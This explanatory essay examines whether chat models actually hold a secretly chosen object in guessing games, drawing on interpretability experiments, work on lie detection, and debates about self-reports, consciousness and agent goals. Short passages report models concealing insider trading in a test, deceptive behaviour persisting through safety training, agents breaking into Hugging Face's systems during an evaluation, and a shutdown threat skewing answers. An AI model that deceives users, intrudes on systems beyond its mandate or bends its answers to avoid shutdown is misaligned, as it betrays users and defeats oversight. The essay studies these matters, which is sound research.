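The best evidence that a stored choice is possible comes from experiments in which models represent something they aren't writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He got a pattern for each word by recording the activations just before the model replied to a prompt like "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for other words. He then measured how closely the activations while the model wrote the sentence matched that pattern, with unrelated words as a baseline.

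The match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but it was above the baseline in both cases. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the match fell to the baseline by the final layer, so the word had practically no effect on what the model wrote. These models can therefore represent a word internally without writing it. But the word was in the instructions, so the models didn't have to choose it, and the match doesn't show that they used it for anything.

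Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to reading a choice back. He forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident. When he added the "bread" pattern to the activations before the forced reply, they apologised less often and sometimes answered that the word was intended. Adding the pattern during the follow-up question had no similar effect. So an answer can depend on activations from an earlier turn even when the text is the same, as a stored choice requires.

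The models Lindsey tested were much less reliable at detecting a planted pattern. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the pattern in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials with no planted pattern. This task is harder than looking up an animal because the model has to detect that something is out of place. Lindsey also used only a few prompts per experiment, and the patterns he planted do not occur in training.

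### Planning a rhyme

When writing poetry, models choose words nobody has given them. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had the model complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers added the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the next line ended in the added word 70% of the time. In the tests that varied the position, the change worked only at the line break.

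The study found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. The model can also prepare several candidates without settling on one, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. *What's the Plan?* builds on this study with simpler methods that work across many models. Altering activations changed the models' rhymes, as well as answers such as "whale" to questions.

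A probe may be able to read a plan that plays no part in the model's output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested more than ten model sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. A guessing-game study that stopped after training a probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the hidden object it read affects the model's answers.

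### Swapping soccer for rugby

A study by Anthropic researchers includes a test that looks a lot like the opening of a guessing game. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. To read the activations, they used a method called the *Jacobian lens*. It measures how a small change in an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

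$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary also gets its own direction in the activations, so the researchers can swap the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" and leave everything else unchanged.

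Just before the model named its sport, the lens showed "Soccer", which was also the model's answer. After the researchers swapped in "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely replies in 88% of trials. The researchers also split the patterns for whole concepts into the part that matched the lens and the rest. Swapping only the matching part succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest succeeded in 5%, although it made up about 93% of the pattern.

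Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the lens reading as showing what Claude "picked". The reading can't distinguish an earlier choice from one made only when answering, because a model about to say "Soccer" will represent the word just before saying it in both cases. The swap covered every token, including the last one before the answer, so it can't distinguish them either. The experiment also had no questions between the instruction to think of a sport and the request to name it.

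Other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues fill part of this gap. In one, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". The instruction named neither fruit, so the model had gone from the category to specific fruits without writing them, though not to a single fruit. When the model was told to work out $3^2-2$ during the same copying task, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

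In another experiment, they planted the word "lightning" in the user's message. The model mentioned the word only when it reached the part of its reply where it said what it had detected. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carry such words from token to token cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Disabling other heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate. Sonnet 4.5 therefore has machinery that could retrieve a silently chosen object.

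### One change that alters many answers

The model would have to use a stored animal to answer many different questions, such as those about its size, diet and stripes. Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar with words in the prompt. When they replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to fit China. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer became the most likely one in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

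The method also works on a word that is absent from the text. To say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model first has to identify a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Unlike in a guessing game, however, the model isn't free to choose the animal, because the question determines it.

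These experiments also give an idea of how many layers are left for calculating with a hidden number once it has formed. In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful words appeared in the lens from about 38% of the way through the layers to about 92%. When Opus 4.5 calculated $(4+17)\times2+7$, the 21 reached the top of the lens list about 71% of the way through, the 42 about eight percentage points later, and the 49 only in the final layers. If a hidden number formed as late as that 21, the remaining layers might allow a short calculation about it, but not a long one.

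Numbers are a poor choice for this test, even though they are the easiest to score. Swaps of number words often failed, and their patterns were weak to begin with. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form the lens doesn't match. The lens also covers only single-token words. If it shows no 37 after "I have chosen one", the model could still have stored a 37.

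Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. The company has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models. It also says that a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### What a guessing-game study should look for

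No published study appears to have probed or swapped activations in a guessing game with follow-up questions. The entity game of Luo and colleagues would suit such a study well. Its instructions list the attributes of every object, so the tester knows in advance which answers should change when one object replaces another. The tester would need a model with public weights. The model should also already give consistent answers in separate branches, because otherwise there is no consistency for a stored object to explain.

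The tester should look for the object at the words "I have chosen one" as well as at the later questions. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any point. The model could still use the words that had dropped out, because attention could reach the earlier tokens. Likewise, if the model has chosen a tiger, the lens might not show it while the player talks about something else, even though it is still available to the model.

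The table shows what three kinds of player should do if the game leads to a tiger and the tester changes only the activations at the claim.

| Test | Stored choice | Deferred choice | Favourite worked out afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts the animal named later | yes, well above the controls | only as far as the opening makes some animals likelier | possibly, because the opening determines the favourite |
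| Swap tiger for horse | the name and the answers about attributes change to fit a horse | no more change than after the same swap in a conversation without a choice | answers still fit a tiger |
| Remove the tiger pattern | answers no longer reliably fit a tiger | no more change than after a random removal | answers still fit a tiger |

The first row can't distinguish a stored choice from a favourite, so the verdict depends on the two interventions. These need their own control, in which the opening text names the tiger and the tester makes the same changes at that word. If swapping the animal there doesn't change the answers, the method is too weak for this model, and a failed swap at "I have chosen one" isn't evidence about whether the model stored a choice.

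The swap might also change the animal the model names but not its answers about stripes or diet. The reader on LessWrong predicted this result for a choice that forms in a late layer. The tester could check by comparing answers to easy questions with answers to questions that take several steps. If the model stores "horse" so late that few layers remain to use it, the answer to "Is it a horse?" should follow the swap more often than the answer to "Does its name end in a vowel?"

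## What the results say about commitment

When a chat model without private notes writes "I have chosen a number", it is usually false. In the published tests, such models rarely gave answers in separate branches of a conversation that all fit a single object, and a fixed favourite could explain many of the cases where they did. People have concluded from this that models lie, that they aren't conscious, and that agents built on them can't keep a goal.

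### Whether the claim is a lie

Shkolnikov defines deceit as an output that misrepresents information the system has and is intended both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective, so a false sentence alone does not qualify. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and another to decide whether it "will" or "will not" admit this. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and won't admit it, but the coin tosses produce that sentence regardless of its effect on anyone.

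The conversation calls for the model to say it has chosen a number, so the claim isn't random. If one person says "think of a number and tell me when you have one", the other nearly always replies "got it", and a model trained on human text will do the same. In Shkolnikov's game, "DONE" was the only permitted reply. In the trials by Huang and colleagues, the tester typed the acknowledgement, so it can't have been a lie by the model.

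The claim would be a lie only if the model also represented, while writing it, that it had no number. This is possible, since recent models were probably trained on explanations of how chat models work. The admissions that Baldelli and colleagues drew from ChatGPT and Claude don't settle the question, because they don't show what either model represented two turns earlier.

Whether a model has made a hidden choice matters to people who study lying in models. Suppose a researcher tells a model to choose a number secretly, then continues the conversation in two separate branches. In one, the researcher asks for the number and the model answers "7". In the other, the researcher asks "Is it 7?", the model answers "no", and the researcher labels the "no" a lie. If the model hadn't chosen a number, the "no" doesn't conceal one, and a lie detector trained on such examples would learn from wrong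 labels.

Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chatbots as playing roles, suggest sorting falsehoods by how they behave when the user regenerates the reply:

- If the chatbot is making something up, the replies will differ widely.
- If it is repeating an error from its training, they will hardly differ. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions.
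- If it is playing a deceiver, the replies may also be stable, but they will depend on what the listener knows. A chatbot in the role of a crooked car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on which fact each buyer lacks.

By this standard, the number a model reveals at the end of the game is often made up. A model's claim to have a number looks more like the World Cup error, because most models make that claim whenever the game requires it.

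A tester could check for deception by varying what the model is told about the player. Both versions of the opening would tell the model that it can't keep a number it hasn't written down, but only one would add that the player knows this too. If the model claimed to have a number in mind mainly when it wasn't told that the player knew, that would be evidence of deception. Shkolnikov's insider-trading experiment has this design, and both models tested leaned more towards concealment when the fictional manager didn't already know about the tip.

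Another defence is that the claim is only a move in a game. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that actors and novelists knowingly say false things but expect their audience to recognise them as fiction. It raises the same doubt about a test that tells a model to play a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, since the model may treat the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise.

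The comparison only partly fits Twenty Questions. The rules let the chooser hide the object but require the chooser to have one, and the player plans questions on that assumption. ChatGPT's reply to Baldelli and colleagues described its claim as role-play. That explanation would satisfy a player who already knew how chat models work. Other players are in the position Wheeler was in before he learned that his friends had not chosen a word, except that they may never find out.

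So the claim is false and can mislead people, but there is no good evidence that it is a lie. Huang and colleagues call it a "false promise" and warn that models may deceive users by sounding plausible. This fairly describes the effect. Baldelli and colleagues think a model without private memory has to choose between inventing a secret and admitting it has none. Such a model could also offer to write the number in code before the first question, which would make the claim true.

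### Trusting other reports a model makes about itself

A model that reports a number it doesn't have could also report reasons, feelings or intentions it doesn't have, so confident wording is no evidence that such a report is true. This one failure isn't a reason to dismiss all such reports, though, because some are much more reliable than others.

Models reliably report choices that are in their text, as Shkolnikov's control showed, but they are less reliable when explaining why they made those choices. When the software had sampled an option and added it to the history, the models gave reasons that fit that option, although chance had helped to select it. When the instructions supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, the models gave the supplied reason. Models can therefore explain a choice accurately when the reason is in their text, but they can also invent a reason when it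 isn't, and the invented explanation may sound the same as an accurate one.

The evidence on reports about activations is mixed. Lindsey's best model detected and named a planted pattern only about one time in five. In a comment on the post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a researcher describes a test that is harder to pass by making something up, in which the model must say which of five sentences contains a planted pattern. A model that merely agrees that something feels odd would have to guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. The researcher reports that accuracy rises with model size. If this informal result replicates, some self-reports depend on the state they describe.

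*How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* also argues that some self-reports track internal states, but adds that *confabulation*, an invented account that the speaker doesn't recognise as invented, often explains the same behaviour just as well. The only way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. A model can pass that test for one kind of state and fail it for another.

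### The argument against consciousness

Kuhn draws the boldest conclusion from the number game. He thinks the results should strongly incline us to deny that such models are conscious. Chatbots tend to say that they are conscious, and some people take this as a reason to believe it. When a person claims to have chosen a number, that number stays the same whichever question comes next. The models Kuhn tested made the same claim, but their answers in different branches implied different numbers. Kuhn infers that when such models talk about their own minds, they are following patterns in text that conscious people wrote, not describing a stable inner state.

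The middle of this argument is stronger than its conclusion. If a thermometer shows 20 degrees in every room, its reading isn't evidence that your room is at 20 degrees, or that it isn't. Similarly, finding that a model's reports are unreliable removes a reason to think it is conscious, but doesn't give a reason to think it isn't. The failed game would count against consciousness only if a system without experiences were more likely to fail than a system with them. Most of the replies under Kuhn's post dispute that such a system is more likely to fail.

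One reader imagines a person who wakes up with no memory of the previous day and finds a transcript in which they said they had thought of a number. That person couldn't answer questions about the number consistently, no matter how conscious they were.

The comparison fits Gemini 3, which apparently chose "GALAXY" and then lost it along with its hidden reasoning. It fits Kuhn's models less well, because they would not have lost a number they had settled on silently and so probably never had one. They are more like a party guest who politely claims to have thought of something but hasn't. That guest is as conscious as everyone else, but will also contradict themselves if the questions are awkward enough.

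Other readers point out that people also give false accounts of their own thoughts, and may forget their number partway through or switch to an easier one. The reply in the discussion is that people do this much less often, and that a person can hold a number steady for long enough to measure. That seems right for numbers. But people often misreport why they did something, and they are conscious when they do, so a false self-report can't show that the speaker isn't conscious. One participant accepts that, by Kuhn's reasoning, more or less random human reports about inner states would suggest that our own sense of being conscious is fictitious, but adds that we have no evidence that human reports are like this.

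Reasoning models cause a different problem for the argument, because they can pass the test by writing the number in their hidden reasoning. Kuhn calls this cheating, and argues that adding a scratchpad gives us no reason to think a system is conscious if we had none before. A commenter replies that people do much the same, and invites the reader to try to pick a random number without saying it inwardly, picturing it or representing it in any other symbolic form.

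Kuhn is right that a scratchpad is poor evidence of consciousness, but this also weakens his case. If a model that fails the test can pass once it has somewhere to write, the test measures access to a scratchpad. A developer might also train a model to choose a number early, based on the wording of the request, and use it in every answer. That model would pass without a scratchpad, but hardly anyone would conclude that the training had made it conscious.

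Zarncke, who devised the experiment, no longer thinks it reveals much about consciousness. He still thinks it shows something important about how language models work, but he questions why one particular arrangement of memory and processing should decide whether a system is conscious. He distinguishes three kinds of memory. A person's long-term memory loosely corresponds to files and past conversations that a model can look up. Short-term memory corresponds to the transcript, which a model can reproduce far more exactly than a person can repeat a conversation. The game tests only the third kind, the few things in awareness at one time, such as the number a person is thinking of. The nearest counterpart in a model is its activations.

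*The state of AI consciousness research* discusses the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, and *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience is like from the inside. In these terms, the number game shows at most that one item, a silently chosen number, is not available for report. Some philosophers reject the distinction because they think access is all there is to experience. Even for them, one missing item is a small part of the question, since a model can reason about and report much else. According to the article, no single experiment is likely to settle the question soon.

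The game could help check the methods people use to study consciousness, even if it tells us little about consciousness itself. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that models' claims about their own consciousness are hard to trust because models copy people, who say they are conscious, and companies instruct models to deny it. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by changing activations. When the researchers turned down patterns associated with deception and role-play, models mostly said they had conscious experience. When the researchers turned the patterns up, models mostly denied it. The same changes affected how accurately the models answered factual questions, so the researchers suggest that the patterns may relate to honesty in general.

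The number game would be a good test of that suggestion, because branching can show that a model has no number. If turning the patterns down makes a model more honest about itself, the model should also claim to have a number less often. If it claims one just as often, its claims to have experiences under the same treatment deserve less weight.

### Goals and personas

Huang and colleagues extend their results to *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools. They argue that an agent has to hold commitments and keep track of goals without constantly writing them down, and that the missing hidden state explains why agents drift away from their goals. Luo and colleagues also link the hidden choice to goals, calling the secretly selected object an "implicit goal". They conclude that models lack the stability that a believable personality needs.

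Most goals, unlike a hidden number, don't depend on the kind of memory that the guessing game tests. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Oslo, the instruction stays in the transcript, and the model receives it again at every step. A tendency to be polite or cautious comes from training and is stored in the model's weights, which don't change between turns.

Shkolnikov provides the comparison missing from Luo and colleagues' results. A model without an established choice might answer 3, then 7, 1 and 8 when asked repeatedly for its option. When the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, the drift rate fell to practically zero.

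Agents can also drift from goals that are in their instructions, but that needs a different explanation. Huang and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to recent text. If so, the model has the goal but fails to act on it, much as GPT-4o contradicted itself in most of its comparison games even with its object named in every question. Writing the goal down therefore helps an agent only if the goal wasn't already in its instructions.

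The guessing-game results apply to plans that an agent makes and doesn't record. Suppose a company uses a model to sell a second-hand car. A minimum price of £5,000 written into the instructions stays in the text for the model to refer to. But if the instructions tell the model to choose a minimum and keep it to itself, the model has no fixed limit. Whether it accepts £4,900 will then depend on how the haggling has gone, and a persistent buyer may talk the price down further.

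A fictional character is a milder case. If a user asks a made-up shopkeeper where she grew up, the model invents a town, which then stays in the transcript. Another user may get a different town, but this rarely matters. Luo and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with a model whose target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda while all its answers remain true of both. Few readers of a story would notice or mind such a change. An unsettled fact becomes a problem when earlier replies were supposed to depend on it, as in a detective story where the model gives clues before choosing the murderer.

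The missing store is not reassuring, because a harmful aim can instead be in the weights, the instructions or an agent's files. Shkolnikov cites experiments in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively and the behaviour survived later safety training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In Shkolnikov's account, which involves no unspoken choice, the prompt supplied the agents' objective, they exchanged messages stored outside the models, and the surrounding software kept calling them and maintained their state.

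### Simulated patients

A medical student who practises on a chatbot playing a patient relies on the chatbot to keep a hidden choice fixed. Baldelli and colleagues warn that the exercise can be "silently flawed" and cite an estimate that tutoring of all kinds makes up 10.2% of ChatGPT use.

The exercise can go wrong even if the model playing the patient never contradicts itself. Suppose the student learns that the patient has joint pain and a rash but no fever, and suggests lupus. The model replies that the illness was psoriatic arthritis. Both diagnoses fit the patient's answers, and if the student had regenerated the last reply, the model might have confirmed lupus. The student has been told, arbitrarily, that a reasonable diagnosis was wrong. The symptoms may also not resemble any real illness closely, because a model that makes them up one at a time can produce a combination that doctors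 seldom see.

Researchers who build simulated patients usually avoid this by writing the case first. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulator with a structured record that the model playing the doctor can't see. If the doctor asks for a finding in the record, the simulator returns the recorded text word for word. If the finding is missing, it gives a standard reply, for example that the test was not performed or that the patient denies the symptom.

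This keeps the answers the same in every branch, but if nobody asked the real patient about a symptom, the record doesn't support "the patient denies this symptom." *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) is stricter. It requires any detail the simulator adds to be compatible with the case and distinguishable from what the source supports. *MedConceal* (2026) handles private worries in a similar way. Its patient profiles, built from questions that clinicians answered on Reddit, include fields that only the simulator can see, and the simulated patient reveals the worries gradually.

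Once the case is written down, the main difficulties become oversharing and a lack of variety in behaviour, which *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names as the most common problems with simulated patients. A model that can read the illness tends to tell the student too much about it. For a teacher with an ordinary chatbot, the advice is to put the illness and its main findings in instructions that the student doesn't see, and then check that the patient doesn't give them away.

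### When deferring the choice is good enough

A commenter under Kuhn's post says deferring the choice is a valid way to play, though not how a person with an inner monologue would do it. It is valid for a casual game, because a model that defers correctly gives the player the same chances as someone who chose at the start.

That equality requires the model to draw its answers with the right probabilities, which it doesn't do at a low temperature. Suppose a player tries to find a number from 1 to 100 by naming one number after another. This takes 50.5 guesses on average against someone who picked evenly at the start. A model that defers its choice and always gives the likelier answer will say no as long as more than two numbers remain, so the player needs at least 99. The player can avoid this delay by asking questions that split the remaining numbers evenly, such as "Is it above 50?", because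 seven of them are enough against either opponent. A model that leans towards "yes" instead lets the player win too soon, as in the Fiddler AI article, where leading questions turned the object into a spacecraft.

Deferring the choice is also harder than making it, because the host has to make sure some word still fits. If a Hangman host shows six blanks and denies A, E, I, O and U, "rhythm" is one of very few words left, and denying Y as well leaves practically none. The host may not notice this until the player asks for the word.

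A real choice is necessary when something outside the conversation depends on the object. If two teams compete to find the same number in separate chats, a model that puts off choosing may lead them to different numbers. If there is a prize, the model's last answer decides who wins, and the model may favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the object, such as the shutdown threat in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment. In these cases, and in a raffle or a graded exam, someone has to record the object beforehand where the model can read it and an organiser can check it afterwards.

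When it is acceptable for the model to defer its choice, it can say so. Zarncke suggests replacing "think of a number" with wording that doesn't borrow from human thought, such as a request to narrow down a set of data. The model could then open with "I'll make sure that at least one number always fits my answers", a promise the player can check at the end of the game.
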